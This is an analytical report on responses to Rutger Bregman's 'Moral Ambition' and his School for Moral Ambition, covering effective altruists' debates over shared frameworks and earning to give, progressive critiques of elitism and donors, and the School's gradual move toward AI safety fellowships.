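# Reactions to Rutger Bregman's call for ambitious people to work on AI safety

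## What Bregman asks of talented people, and how AI safety became part of it

Rutger Bregman is a Dutch historian. In *Utopia for Realists* he argues for universal basic income and open borders, and in *Humankind* he argues that people are essentially good. In 2024 he published *Moral Ambition* in Dutch (the English edition followed in 2025) and co-founded the School for Moral Ambition, a nonprofit that helps professionals and students move into work on large social problems. His three books have sold 2.5 million copies, according to SXSW London's short biography, *Rutger Bregman*.

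Since 2025 Bregman and the School have counted AI safety among those problems. AI safety is research, policy and advocacy meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including loss of human control over it. Effective altruists, book reviewers, progressive critics and technology commentators have replied to the call, though many were responding to something broader than AI.

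### The argument of *Moral Ambition*

"Moral ambition" is Bregman's phrase for the will to use one's talents on the world's largest problems and to be judged by results. The Irish Times (2025) quotes him defining it as "the will to make the world a wildly better place".

Bregman begins with the claim that too many able graduates waste their talent in consulting, finance and corporate law, which he calls the "Bermuda Triangle of talent". In Prospect's *Rutger Bregman thinks our best days are ahead of us* (2024), he credited the image to a friend, Simon van Teutem, and said he avoids calling these people greedy because they just answer that their critics aren't clever enough to keep up. Instead, he tells them that they are boring and that a career lasts only about 2,000 working weeks.

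Bregman is about as hard on idealists who get nothing done. In *Rutger Bregman on How to Live a Moral Life* (2025), he described them to Yascha Mounk as "noble losers" who care more about their own purity than about the people they want to help. *‘Moral Ambition’ Is Too Ambitious, and Not Ambitious Enough* (2025), a review in Oxford Political Review, describes the book as especially harsh on people who study ethics and never act on their own conclusions.

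His main historical evidence is the British campaign against the slave trade. Ten of the twelve founders of its leading society owned companies. They impressed the prime minister, William Pitt, by telling him that about a fifth of white sailors died on the voyages, because they expected this to move politicians more than the suffering of the enslaved. Bregman says Dutch and French abolitionists mostly preached. The few countries he compares differed in many other ways, so the comparison illustrates his view more than it proves it.

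The next step is to choose a problem. Bregman told Mounk that he is no moral philosopher and prefers causes where hardly anyone defends the other side, such as fighting tobacco, which kills 8 million people a year, or malaria, which kills 600,000. He thinks the real disagreement is about methods. Fair trade appeals to almost everyone, but he says economists have found that the extra money ends up with middlemen. He therefore recommends seeking out critics and building quick feedback loops. Mounk was less sure that choosing goals is the easy part, and cited his grandparents, who devoted themselves to communism with a good deal of moral ambition.

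AI safety doesn't fit this advice well. Nobody is in favour of losing control of AI, but people disagree about whether it could happen at all, which isn't true of malaria. It is also hard to get quick feedback on efforts to prevent a catastrophe that has not yet occurred.

How much good a career change does then depends on its counterfactual impact, the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened without them. Suppose a lawyer leaves a bank for a tobacco-control group and raises the chance of a new regulation by five percentage points. If the runner-up for the post would have raised it by four, the lawyer's counterfactual impact is one percentage point on the regulation, plus whatever good the runner-up does elsewhere. The same reasoning supports leaving the bank, since the bank will hire another lawyer. The School for Moral Ambition writes in its *Frequently Asked Questions*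 that it measures the fellowships by the impact of fellows' work, during and after the programme, relative to cost. As stated, that measure does not subtract what would have happened anyway.

Finally, Bregman wants people to act in organised groups. His model is Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate who drew Ivy League graduates to Washington in the late 1960s and 1970s. At one point a third of Harvard Law School applied to work with Nader, Bregman said in *Power to Truth*, an interview by Stanford's Corporations and Society Initiative, and he credited the group with a hand in more than two dozen federal laws. (Nader also arguably gave the 2000 election to George W. Bush, as Oxford Political Review notes and Bregman admits.)

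At Stanford, Bregman advised students who were still unsure to find peers who want to do good and to make a public pledge, such as to give away a share of their future income or to keep a consulting job only temporarily. He also said he was increasingly interested in earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income.

The School for Moral Ambition offers a version of each. Its Circles are free, peer-led groups of six to eight people, and its fellowships pay people while they change careers. In *Founding To Give*, its programme with the charity incubator Ambitious Impact, start-up founders pledge at least half of what they personally earn from selling their companies. Under the detailed terms, the pledge applies to earnings above $900,000.

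### Putting AI safety through the School's test

The School for Moral Ambition chooses problems that are sizable, solvable and sorely overlooked, which it calls the SSS framework. These criteria closely match the ITN framework (importance, tractability, neglectedness) of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Bregman has distanced himself from that movement. In *The Moral Ambition Fellowships Explained*, the School adds that it looks for problems where talented generalists can have the most impact.

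**Sizable.** Tobacco deaths can be counted, but the worst harms that people in AI safety worry about have not happened, so one has to estimate their probability and multiply it by their scale. For example, a 1% chance of an event that kills 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, or ten years of tobacco's toll. At 0.1%, it is one year's toll. The result depends almost entirely on the estimated probability. A person who puts it near zero could still find AI sizable because of other harms, such as fraud or job losses, but that would be a different argument for a different kind of work.

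To show that AI risk is **solvable**, one has to show that more people doing specific work would lower it. For tobacco control, the School points to steep declines in smoking and deaths in countries with strong measures. The closest example for AI in the School's own history is the European Union's AI Act. Jan-Willem van Putten, one of the School's co-founders, had earlier trained technology experts for policy work in Brussels, and Bregman wrote in the School for Moral Ambition's *After 10 Years of Writing, It’s Time to Take Action* (2024) that these fellows contributed significantly to the Act. Bregman is also a founder and is describing a colleague's work. Even if his account is entirely accurate, it shows that outsiders can help shape a law, but not whether the law makes dangerous AI less likely. It does suggest that the School's generalists would fit in policy work, since much technical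 safety research requires specialists.

AI safety is **sorely overlooked** only if too few people work on it for the size of the problem, and if newcomers would add to their number instead of displacing others. The field already has fellowships. OpenAI (2026) announced one in safety for outside researchers, running from September 2026 to February 2027. C2D3's *ERA*, a notice on a Cambridge University site, advertised a ten-week, fully funded fellowship on risks from frontier AI for the summer of 2026. A field can have several fellowships and still be short of people, but a new programme has more to prove when others exist. The School adds little if it mainly recruits people who would have applied to an existing programme, but it could add a lot if Bregman reaches lawyers and consultants who had never considered AI safety.

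So AI safety can pass the test, but only with a probability estimate and some evidence about recruitment, both of which were less necessary for tobacco.

### From a side theme to a main one

The School had a connection to AI from the start, but AI was not yet one of its causes. Van Putten's Brussels programme gave Bregman the idea for the fellowships. He asked whether the same model could draw people away from oil, tobacco, pharmaceuticals and finance. When he announced the School in March 2024, the problems he listed were climate change, tax evasion, extreme poverty and the tobacco industry.

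The book seems to have had much the same emphasis, with AI at most a minor theme in how Bregman presented it. In the definition The Irish Times quotes, he lists climate change, corruption, inequality and "the next pandemic" as the great challenges, but not AI. Prospect's profile covered the book and the new School without mentioning AI. In the interview with Mounk, Bregman drew his examples from tobacco, factory farming and malaria, while Mounk brought up artificial general intelligence in an aside about the future of liberalism.

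That changed in November 2025 with Bregman's four Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual lecture series, which he titled *Moral Revolution*. The first was about moral decay among elites, and the second was about abolitionists, suffragettes and civil rights campaigners. In the third he set out a programme for the present, including fairer taxes and regulation of technology.

Bregman devoted much of his fourth lecture to AI. At Stanford on 11 November, he told the audience that "a revolutionary technology is threatening our very existence", according to *Rutger Bregman on Fighting For Humanity In the Age of the Machine*, published by Stanford's Corporations and Society Initiative. In *Tempering the power of the machine*, a text adapted from the lectures, he wrote that technology companies are racing to create "alien minds" that people may not be able to control. He also made the more familiar complaint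 that phones and social media have made people lonely and distracted, and that AI companions will make this worse. He drew a parallel with the temperance movement, the nineteenth-century campaign against alcohol, and predicted that a small group of citizens could start a similar movement against the AI arms race.

This was a call for a citizens' movement and for regulation. It wasn't yet advice to take a job in AI safety, although the two are compatible.

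A week later, on 18 November, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Can AI Lead Us to the Good Life?* (2025) connected the book to AI more directly. The interviewer asked whether building a technology that could save or destroy the world is a moral pursuit, and said such questions were at the heart of *Moral Ambition*. That is a fair extension of Bregman's argument about what clever people should do with their working lives, but weaker evidence of what he had written about AI.

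Bregman's view of AI safety work had changed considerably. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) admitted that when he first met young researchers who had devoted their careers to rogue AI, he thought "what a waste of talent".

### What the School actually offers

The fellowships changed more slowly than the speeches. The School for Moral Ambition's *Meet the Inaugural Cohort of the Moral Ambition Fellowships* introduced its first 22 fellows, who began in September 2024 and worked on the shift away from animal protein and on tobacco. The School's *Fellowship Summit 2026* (2026) advertised talks at the March 2026 graduation by fellows who had fought restrictions on the labelling of veggie burgers and exposed funding gaps in tobacco control.

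The 2026 policy fellowships cover food, tax and tobacco, in four programmes:

- Tobacco-Free Future (European Union)
- Food Transition (European Union)
- Tax Fairness (global)
- Food System Reform (United States)

The fellowships are for people in mid-career. Fellows usually train for a month and then spend six months at a charity or think tank. In Belgium, they receive €4,000 a month before tax. In the American programme, however, fellows first raise the money for their own placements.

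AI safety is one of the causes named for the School's university fellowships in the United States. The School began these at Harvard, where it hopes to draw students away from banks and consultancies. In September 2026, *If you've lost faith in this generation, watch this five-minute video* (Bregman, 2026) announced an expansion to Princeton, Brown, Vanderbilt and Stanford. Each student gets $15,000 for a ten-week summer internship, working full-time on causes "like lead poisoning or child poverty or ending factory farming or AI safety". Each of the five universities has twelve places, which makes sixty across all the causes.

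It isn't clear how many of the sixty could work on AI. The School for Moral Ambition's *U.S. University Fellowships* page lists climate change, wealth inequality and global health as examples, but not AI safety. One of the eleven host organisations is called AI Plan, but the page doesn't describe what it does. The School set out to recruit Harvard's class of 2028 as sophomores, as banks do for internships after the junior year, so the first internships would fall in the summer of 2027.

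By late November 2026, the School for Moral Ambition had also added "AI In Europe" to the cause areas on its *Career Fellowships* page, beside tax, tobacco and food. The text above the list still referred to three causes, and the description of placements covered only those three. None of the more than sixty host organisations listed had a name that suggested work on AI. Applications for the next round open in spring 2027.

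As of early December 2026, the School has published no confirmed placement in AI safety and no terms for a dedicated AI fellowship, though it appears to be preparing one. That fellowship may not focus on AI safety. In its short case for "AI In Europe", the School argues that the United States controls 74% of the world's computing power and Europe less than 7%, and that whoever owns the power writes the rules. This is an argument about European dependence, and someone could accept all of it without considering the risk of losing control of AI, or could conclude that Europe should build powerful AI faster.

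Much of the criticism from 2024 and 2025 concerns who gets to do good and on what terms, and it was written when the School's fellows worked on food and tobacco. CounterPunch's *How Elites Rebrand Power as Virtue* (2025), published in May, attacked the School as a project for "Ivy League grads, McKinsey consultants, social entrepreneurs" who would never have to surrender any power. That objection would apply just as well to a fellow lobbying against cigarettes. Oxford Political Review published its essay that October. Both pieces came out before the Stanford lecture.

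## Effective altruists' responses, 2023 to 2026: shared ideas, missing credit and doubts about quitting a job

Effective altruists had been discussing Bregman's project since before the book came out, and many of them knew him as an ally. James Herbert of EA Netherlands, the movement's Dutch organisation, recalls that in 2022 Bregman was writing popular articles about effective altruism for the news site De Correspondent, discussing it on his podcast and speaking at the movement's events, including a conference in Rotterdam. In mid-2022, EA Netherlands thought he might launch something that would bring it a rush of new people.

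In November 2022 the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's best-known example of earning to give, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. By mid-2023, according to Herbert, Bregman had withdrawn his wholehearted endorsement of effective altruism and started work on the School. (The website Big Think later wrote that Bregman saw the movement's demise coming long before Bankman-Fried's downfall. That is hard to square with how much he was promoting it in 2022.)

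The two groups still shared people. In January 2024, *Various roles at The School for Moral Ambition* (Tremlett, 2024) advertised the School's first jobs on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and described Bregman's forthcoming book as inspired by effective altruism. One reader, who evidently took the School to be part of the movement, complained about internships at €1,000 a month and asked whether this was how "we, the EA community" wanted to treat young talent. As late as 2026, an EA opportunities board listed the School's Harvard fellowship under "Building effective altruism".

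### What Bregman borrowed

The clearest borrowing is the test for choosing a problem.

| ITN framework | SSS framework | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Sizable | How much harm does the problem do? |
| Tractability | Solvable | How much would extra effort achieve? |
| Neglectedness | Sorely overlooked | How little effort goes into it now? |

Effective altruists sometimes write the ITN framework as a product:

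good done per extra euro = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Here importance is the good done by solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra euro increases those resources. Suppose the world spends €10 million a year on one problem and €1 billion on another. An extra €1 million adds 10% to the first budget and 0.1% to the second, so if the problems are equally important and tractable, the money does 100 times as much good on the first.

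Bregman's three criteria are plainly the same as effective altruists', but instead of multiplying scores he draws three overlapping circles with "moral ambition" in the middle, as the interviewer notes in Vox's *Does your job feel pointless?* (2025). Taken literally, this is a different test. When scores are multiplied, a very high score for importance can make up for a low score for tractability, so someone who thinks little can be done about AI risk might still rank it first. In Bregman's diagram, a problem outside the "solvable" circle is excluded, though this may just be a feature of the drawing.

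Patrick Gruban's January 2025 review of the German edition has the highest score of any post on the EA Forum's *School for Moral Ambition* topic page. Gruban read the book in one sitting and now recommends it to people who would rather start with stories than with a career guide. He noticed that Bregman replaces "counterfactuals" with a term from sport, "value over replacement player", and that he relies heavily on examples from effective altruism but discusses the movement mainly in connection with FTX. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, gets one footnote out of more than 500.

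An organiser from EA Barcelona was much more critical in the comments, calling the SSS framework a "pretty blatant repackaging" of ITN before reading the book. After reading it, the organiser said they enjoyed it and felt newly motivated, but found parts of it "uncomfortably close to plagiarism". According to the organiser, Bregman never says where the three criteria come from. He spends a chapter praising Charity Entrepreneurship (now Ambitious Impact) but mentions its roots in effective altruism only in a later chapter that mostly criticises the movement.

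The organiser also worried that if a Moral Ambition Circle started in Barcelona and the local EA group offered to work with it, the Circle's members might wonder why a movement with a worse reputation was claiming their ideas.

Bregman's 2,000 working weeks, at forty hours each, come to 80,000 hours, the career length that gives the effective altruist organisation 80,000 Hours its name. Brennan, who appears to be the same Barcelona organiser, joked in *The best short explainer I've seen on Moral Ambition* (2025) that the choice of unit depends on which movement one leans towards. The post warmly recommended a video based on an interview with Bregman. Outside the movement, Jacobin's review *Rich and Successful Enough to Be Moral* (2025) also traces the book's ideas to effective altruism and to Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours.

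Bregman does credit effective altruism when someone asks. When the Vox interviewer called SSS a rephrasing of ITN, he didn't dispute it, and he had just described moral ambition as "effective altruism for normies". In *On Moral Ambition with Rutger Bregman*, he told the podcast hosts Ashtari and McElhone that the School's choice of causes came from "prioritization researchers", whom he placed in a fairly new branch of social science. He talked about effective altruism by name only after one of the hosts brought it up, and then he spoke generously and at length.

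The charge that Bregman's book fails to give credit looks fair. He reworded a simple test and admits the connection in interviews, so "plagiarism" is too strong, but most readers of the book won't hear those interviews.

### Quakers and Evangelicals

Bregman's main defence is a comparison with British abolitionism. Quakers drove the early campaign against the slave trade, he told Ashtari and McElhone, but most people found them too strange to follow. The campaign took off when the more mainstream and charismatic Evangelicals joined. He thinks effective altruists are today's Quakers, right about important things but very weird, and that they need their Evangelicals. He says he came to this view in 2022 and 2023. Herbert says he pulled away in the same period because of FTX, and the two accounts could both be true.

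Bregman also claims to differ from effective altruists on some principles. He told Vox that people should do "a lot of good", not the most good possible. He dislikes the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that anyone who would ruin expensive clothes to save a child from a shallow pond should also give up luxuries to save children abroad. The argument feels to him like "moral blackmail", and he wants people to act out of enthusiasm.

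Neither difference is very large. On the podcast, Bregman said the $40,000 it costs to train one guide dog could instead cure hundreds of people of trachoma, an eye disease, and concluded that one should probably do whatever helps the most. He prefers a mix of motives that is 20% shame and guilt and 80% enthusiasm, and his first chapter is titled "No, you're not fine just the way you are". One forum commenter said that the School is gentler than effective altruism towards its own members but harsher about the lives of everyone else.

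Other effective altruists made a better case for a separate movement. One pointed out that many EA organisations depend on a single large funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), so a new group inside the movement would be affected by every change in that funder's thinking. Another said the movement's reputation was far worse in the United States than in Europe, and that the School might have kept less distance from it if it had planned to work only in Europe. Several thought two movements would reach more people than one.

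Effective altruists also disagreed about how much the extra people matter. In a June 2025 guide to the School, an EA organiser in Lund, Sweden, argued that its 9,000 members should count as only about 90 effective altruists unless they thought hard about which problem to work on, on the grounds that the best work does about 100 times as much good as typical work. A commenter answered that if 1% of the world's middle class gave effectively, they would outweigh all current EA funding even at a hundredth of the impact per person. Another commenter, who had met many people around the School, found that recent fellows and staff cared about effective donating but had given surprisingly little thought to choosing causes. This supports the organiser's lower count, though it is one person's impression.

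By late 2026 the reputational argument had changed. Singer (2026), who helped start effective altruism, reports in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* that the US Department of War had posted that its focus was "Americanism, not effective altruism", while The Economist had put the movement on its cover as "this century's biggest idea". He adds that most people familiar with the movement's ideas support them. An American organisation that wants to work with politicians of both parties might still prefer another name.

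Another, newer reason for distance is specific to AI. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too open to letting AI take over the future, and that "humanists" should lead instead. Bregman fits that description well, but the School would have to show that it is independent, since several of its founders and early staff came from effective altruism.

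### Who works on catastrophic risks?

When EA Netherlands made its plans for 2024, it knew that the School would not work on global catastrophic risks in the near future, so it made these risks one of its own priorities. They are dangers that could kill or harm people worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic or uncontrolled AI.

Herbert called EA Netherlands the "slightly weird and nerdy cousin" of the School. The School would work with successful professionals on mainstream causes. People who wanted to analyse causes more rigorously would go to EA Netherlands, which would also keep the odder subjects, such as wild animal welfare and whether software could have feelings.

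Some effective altruists welcomed the School. One commenter who works on global health wrote that the movement had shifted its energy to the far future and then to AI, and that the School might put charity work back at the centre. That commenter could now be disappointed, because the School names AI safety as a cause for its American students and Bregman now agrees with the forecasters whose careers he once thought a waste.

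The split was only partial. Another reader pointed out that *Moral Ambition* already mentions work on risks from artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) as a promising area. Herbert had also described the School's limits as current rather than permanent.

Much of the division still stands in the Netherlands, where the School's established fellowships are for people working on food, tax or tobacco. An "AI In Europe" fellowship would overlap with EA Netherlands if it dealt with loss of control, and much less if it dealt with Europe's dependence on American computing power. The difference in style may last longer. In mid-2025 the School's community manager was still contrasting its "radical kindness" with the "hyper-rationalist, longtermist vibe" of effective altruism. (Longtermism is the view that protecting people in the far future is a key moral priority.)

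### Would the money do more good?

Some effective altruists doubted that leaving a job was the right advice. Giving What We Can's *10 of the best quotes from Rutger Bregman’s Moral Ambition* (2025) praises the book's boldness and offers the organization's pledge to donate at least 10% of one's income as an alternative. Almost 10,000 people had taken the pledge by June 2025. The reviewer thought most people already want to help and mainly lack a clear way to do it, and argued that anyone who would accept a 10% pay cut for more meaningful work can afford the pledge.

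According to another forum user, Bregman has donated 10% of his income for years, and many people took the pledge because of him. But he objects to earning to give. He told Ashtari and McElhone that a decade on Wall Street changes a person's desires and tightens the "golden handcuffs". At Stanford, he sounded warmer about earning to give.

His worry is reasonable, because if one in ten givers stopped each year, a planned thirty years of donations would shrink to fewer than ten on average. But the School also depends on people persisting. Bregman describes its fellowships as seven months of stipend in return for thirty years of impact, and the same dropout rate would shrink those thirty years just as much.

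A commenter called Vasco put the case for donating into numbers under Gruban's review. He started from an estimate by Benjamin Todd that the best interventions in an area are about 10 times as effective as the average one, and perhaps 100 times. Take someone with an average job in the area who gives 10% of salary to the best interventions:

- If the best are 10 times the average, the donation does 0.1 × 10 = 1 times as much good as the job.
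- If the best are 100 times the average, it does 0.1 × 100 = 10 times as much.

Counting the job as well, this person does 2 to 11 times as much good as a colleague who gives nothing. Vasco then multiplied his result by another ten, on the assumption that ten times as many people work in typical jobs as in the best ones. That doesn't follow, because having ten times as many people in typical jobs doesn't make each of those jobs ten times less useful.

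As it stands, the calculation is an argument for donating, and a person can both donate and change jobs. To see what it implies about quitting, suppose a lawyer earns €150,000 at a firm and would earn €50,000 at a charity, and the best work does 10 times as much good as the average. The table measures good in euros of average charitable spending and assumes the law job itself does neither good nor harm.

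| Choice | From the work | From the donation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to an average job, give 10% | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Stay at the firm, give 10% | 0 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Move to one of the best jobs, give 10% | 500,000 | 50,000 | 550,000 |
| Stay at the firm, give 50% | 0 | 750,000 | 750,000 |

The order is the same if the best work is 100 times the average. Quitting for an average job is still the worst choice, and quitting for an excellent one is far better than the ordinary pledge. The School selects its causes and host organisations, so the calculation is an argument against the School only if it chooses them poorly.

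The table also assumes that a charity gets as much value from its staff as it pays them. If a good lawyer is worth three times the salary, the best job does much better than giving half. But if the runner-up would have done the job 80% as well, the total for the best job falls from 550,000 to 150,000, before counting whatever the runner-up does elsewhere. The answer can change by a factor of ten depending on things that few applicants know about themselves.

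The starting estimate is also unreliable for AI safety. Todd's range rests overwhelmingly on global health data, as Vasco acknowledged, where researchers can count deaths and illnesses. Nobody has comparable results for preventing an AI catastrophe. If donors can't tell the best AI safety work from the average, giving 10% of a salary does only a tenth as much good as an average job. People choosing a job also have trouble telling which work is best.

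Vasco himself favored animal welfare over both AI safety and global health. He estimated that a euro given to the top animal welfare groups does at least 100 times as much good as a euro given to the top groups in either of the other fields. That estimate depends on how one weighs the suffering of chickens and shrimp against human lives.

### Are there jobs to move into?

An animal advocate in the same thread liked the School but worried about its call for people to quit their jobs. The commenter wrote that high-impact roles in animal advocacy were scarce and that moving into the nonprofit world takes time. When a handful of people came for career advice after resigning, the commenter's first thought was to ask whether they could get their old jobs back. Vasco thought high-impact roles were scarce in other fields too.

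The evidence on AI safety is mostly about training programmes. OpenAI's safety fellowship, which the company describes as a pilot, lasts less than five months. ERA:AI advertised another round of its ten-week Cambridge fellowship for early 2027, with tracks in governance, technical governance and technical safety. The organisers of the *Better Futures Fellowship* report 2,361 applicants and more than 1,000 participants over eleven rounds of earlier AI safety courses.

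These figures show that many people want to enter the field and that it has some paid ways in, but not how many permanent jobs there are or how many people apply for each. A thousand course participants could be filling a staff shortage or competing for a few dozen posts, and a lawyer thinking of resigning would need very different advice in each case.

Demand for the School's own places is high. Bregman reports that 8% of Harvard juniors applied to the first cohort there, which would be about 130 people for twelve places, given roughly 1,600 students in a year. A summer internship is also much less risky than quitting a job, since the students return to university afterwards.

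For people in mid-career, the School's fellowships partly answer the objection, because fellows have a placement and usually a stipend before they leave their jobs. A forum post announcing the fellowships, *Moral Ambition Fellowships now open!*, drew an enthusiastic reply from a reader who suggested telling friends and relatives stuck in well-paid but meaningless corporate jobs about them. But the stipend lasts only seven months, after which fellows need to find an employer willing to hire them.

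## Reviewers and progressive critics, 2025 and 2026: elitism, donors and politics

Effective altruists mostly asked whether Bregman's advice would do as much good as it could. Book reviewers and progressive critics asked who the advice was for, whether it left out politics, and what he meant by "moral". Most of these reviewers and critics don't mention AI.

### Who gets invited

The harshest critic is Anita Naidu, a humanitarian and engineer whose article in CounterPunch draws on her dealings with the School. By her account, the School invited her to advise it in 2024. She gave a talk on systemic racism and then sent a written analysis urging the School to shift power to the people most affected by injustice. Its leaders thanked her for her tone and said they had no capacity to continue the conversation. She adds that after she published, Bregman called her "unethical" on social media for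 sharing the experience.

Much of the article is invective, but it also argues that if elites caused much of the trouble, a programme that puts more of them in charge of fixing it may simply protect their position. A consultant who spends seven months on tobacco control keeps the degree, the contacts and the option of going back. Smokers and farm workers, who live with the problems, don't choose which ones the School takes on.

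Others made the point more mildly. The journalist Tim Schwab, in *He built a brand criticizing billionaires. Are billionaires now bankrolling his work?*, reports that the Guardian's reviewer thought the book addressed privileged "high-flyers" and would probably attract complaints about white saviourism. The podcast host David Sirota, in *Are We Trapped In Meaningless Jobs?*, asked whether people take such jobs out of greed or are just trying to escape an affordability crisis. Fryer (2025), in *Book of the day*, a favourable review for the New Zealand Listener, notes that Bregman admits not everyone is free to think beyond the daily struggle. Bregman thinks many people are free to do so, and that they should.

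The School for Moral Ambition answers that it selects policy fellows for skills rather than academic credentials, using a written test task and several interviews. That helps good applicants from little-known universities. The School also describes its selection at Harvard as skill-based, but this helps less there because only Harvard students could apply, so the university's admissions office had already done most of the selecting.

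The School's free Circles are open to anyone. Participants attend eight sessions of two to three hours and spend about as long preparing for each, for a total of 32 to 48 unpaid hours. The Circles don't come with a stipend or a placement. The part-time version of the European fellowship doesn't come with a stipend either, so it suits people with savings or an understanding employer. Most of the project's money goes to the people who get through selection.

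The School has a better argument for recruiting at Harvard. It reports that 58% of the university's 2022 graduates went into consulting, finance or technology, and hopes that redirecting even a few of them will have a "ripple effect" on other campuses. To draw people away from banks, it has to recruit where banks do. The $15,000 summer stipend also matters most to students whose parents couldn't support them through unpaid work. Bregman reports that students at other universities started their own chapters, often before the School had heard of them. But the paid programme has spread only to four other highly selective universities. In reply to Bregman's announcement, one reader wrote that people "excluded from power" might have a more righteous claim to lead, because they know where the system has failed.

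The School is trying to change what elites do with their advantages, and its choice of universities makes sense for that purpose. The choice wouldn't satisfy that reader, who wants other people to have those advantages.

### Careers or collective politics

Jacobin calls Bregman "suspicious of systemic change" and his book shallow self-help. Oxford Political Review makes a similar objection at length. Its reviewer found entrepreneurs and innovators throughout the book, but no government and no mention of democracy. The reviewer argues that charities can move faster than states but depend on states to deliver medical care at scale. Bregman seems to want people to improve the world individually without asking everyone to do it together.

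Ivan March's *On Moral Ambitions* (2026), an otherwise admiring essay for the Guerrilla Foundation, gives the most useful version of this objection. March argues that a rich person who pays a fair share of tax while other rich people don't mostly just becomes less rich. Suppose a thousand people each avoid €1 million in tax. If one of them decides to pay, the treasury gains €1 million, but if that person helps to pass a law that binds all of them, it gains €1 billion. March concludes that the morally ambitious rich have to build tax authorities, regulators and treaties.

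Bregman would probably agree. His main historical examples ended in legislation. The abolitionists needed Parliament, and Nader's reputation rests on federal laws. In *Moral Ambition by Rutger Bregman*, the technologist Boris Smus says the book repeats Nader's advice to lobby congressional staffers instead of their busy bosses. Fryer reports that Bregman presents Rosa Parks as part of a highly organised movement and thinks protest works only with such a movement behind it. In his interview with Mounk, Bregman said reformers need "a whole toolbox" and defended Extinction Rebellion for keeping climate change on the political agenda.

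*Billionaires aren't going to save the planet*, by Bregman's critic reddmonitor, provides further evidence that Bregman sees a role for the state. It quotes him in a 2023 documentary calling health care and education rights that an accountable, democratic government should pay for through taxes. reddmonitor also finds the School's causes "fine, I suppose", but a long way from a critique of capitalism. That fairly describes a disagreement about how much has to change, but it doesn't show that Bregman ignores the state.

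The criticism that holds up is narrower. Bregman's examples are mostly of outsiders putting pressure on the state, and hardly ever of people who work for it or stand for election. Continuations' *Moral Ambition by Rutger Bregman (Book Review)*, by a start-up investor, recommends the book warmly but says it leans far too heavily on nonprofits and ignores both politics and new companies. Smus adds that state-backed science, rather than some fringe subculture, eradicated smallpox.

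Both technology reviewers also worry about Nader's legacy. Drawing on *Abundance* by Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, they argue that the legal tools his followers used against harmful projects now delay solar farms and power lines. So a campaign can win the laws it wants and still do damage decades later, which Bregman's quick feedback loops would not catch.

Naidu also makes a good historical objection. She complains that Bregman made a hero of the British abolitionist Thomas Clarkson without acknowledging the Haitian Revolution, in which enslaved people freed themselves and founded a state. Haiti had been France's richest colony, so Bregman's contrast between British and French abolitionists leaves out the people who did the most to end slavery there.

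### What makes an ambition moral?

Oxford Political Review also complains that Bregman never explains the "moral" in *Moral Ambition*. He asks readers to reduce suffering, but he doesn't say why suffering matters most or what makes a life worth living once a person has enough to eat. He also gives readers who don't already care about strangers no reason to do so. This might be forgivable in a popular book if Bregman weren't so hard on people who spend their time thinking about ethics.

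A Finnish review, *Moraalijulkkis eksyksissä* (roughly, "A moral celebrity gone astray"), describes Bregman's book as a guide to maximising well-being through activism and charity, though Bregman told Vox that he doesn't ask people to do the most good possible.

Bregman described his position to Mounk as a "common-sense view of morality". He argues that moral progress since the abolitionists has meant extending concern to more and more beings, and that each step made the next one easier to see. Many early suffragettes had been abolitionists, and some abolitionists also campaigned for animals. He worries that abstract debate becomes a way of avoiding responsibility.

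Mounk replied that the next logical step can be a terrible one. After the sexual liberation of the 1960s, he said, serious philosophers signed letters calling for the age of consent to be abolished, because it looked like the last remaining taboo. Bregman called this a really good point and gave his own example. Ten years earlier he had favoured liberalising drugs, but he now fears that legal cannabis will become another tobacco industry.

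The book does offer a more practical test, which Smus describes, so Oxford Political Review goes too far in suggesting that Bregman gives no guidance at all. Bregman borrows the test from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who lists six signs that a common practice may be wrong. For example, people have long heard the arguments against it, ridicule its opponents, and find it hard to justify to their children. Smus applied the test to apps that compete for people's attention and thought they failed.

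But the test only identifies wrongs, so it doesn't help anyone choose between two good things. Oxford Political Review suspects Bregman of believing that good things always support one another, whereas Fryer reports that the book attacks this belief as "the illusion of synergy". Both may be right about different parts of the book. Bregman warns campaigners against taking on every cause at once, but he says much less about what to sacrifice when two causes conflict.

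Bregman does sometimes put numbers on harm. His book cites an estimate that a corporate lawyer does about $30,000 of damage to society a year and a commercial banker more than $100,000. Smus found the direction of the estimate plausible but the figures "very fishy".

### The donors and the New York office

Bregman became famous at Davos in 2019 for telling rich people to stop talking about philanthropy and pay their taxes. In 2025, Schwab reported that Bregman's School for Moral Ambition had accepted money from the Gates Foundation and other philanthropies linked to very wealthy families. The Gates Foundation's *The School for Moral Ambition* (2025) records a $75,000 grant in February 2025 for ten months of general operating support. In March, Bregman praised Bill Gates's work on malaria on Trevor Noah's podcast and, according to reddmonitor, did not mention the grant.

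When Schwab asked the School who funded it, Bregman's agent, Anne Strunk, sent him to a list that left out the foundation. Schwab found the foundation mentioned in a document linked elsewhere on the School's website. Strunk told him that "there is no secret or hidden funding", that donors don't influence the work, and that the School was redesigning its site because the information should be easier to find.

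The grant was about 1.3% of the $5.7 million that Schwab says the School had raised. Bregman had also called Gates a genuine philanthropist in a 2019 interview, six years before the School received the money, so the grant is a poor explanation of his opinion. He should still have told listeners about the grant. Naidu goes further and calls the concealment strategic, but a list on the School's own website is weak evidence for that.

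The School for Moral Ambition now discloses more about its donors. Its *how we are funded* page lists more than forty major donors, including the Gates Foundation, in addition to the group of 15 who each gave between €100,000 and €300,000 at the start. Anyone who gives €30,000 or more signs an agreement that the School will publish their name and that they have no influence over strategy. The page doesn't give the amount each major donor contributed, so readers can't tell how much the School depends on any one of them.

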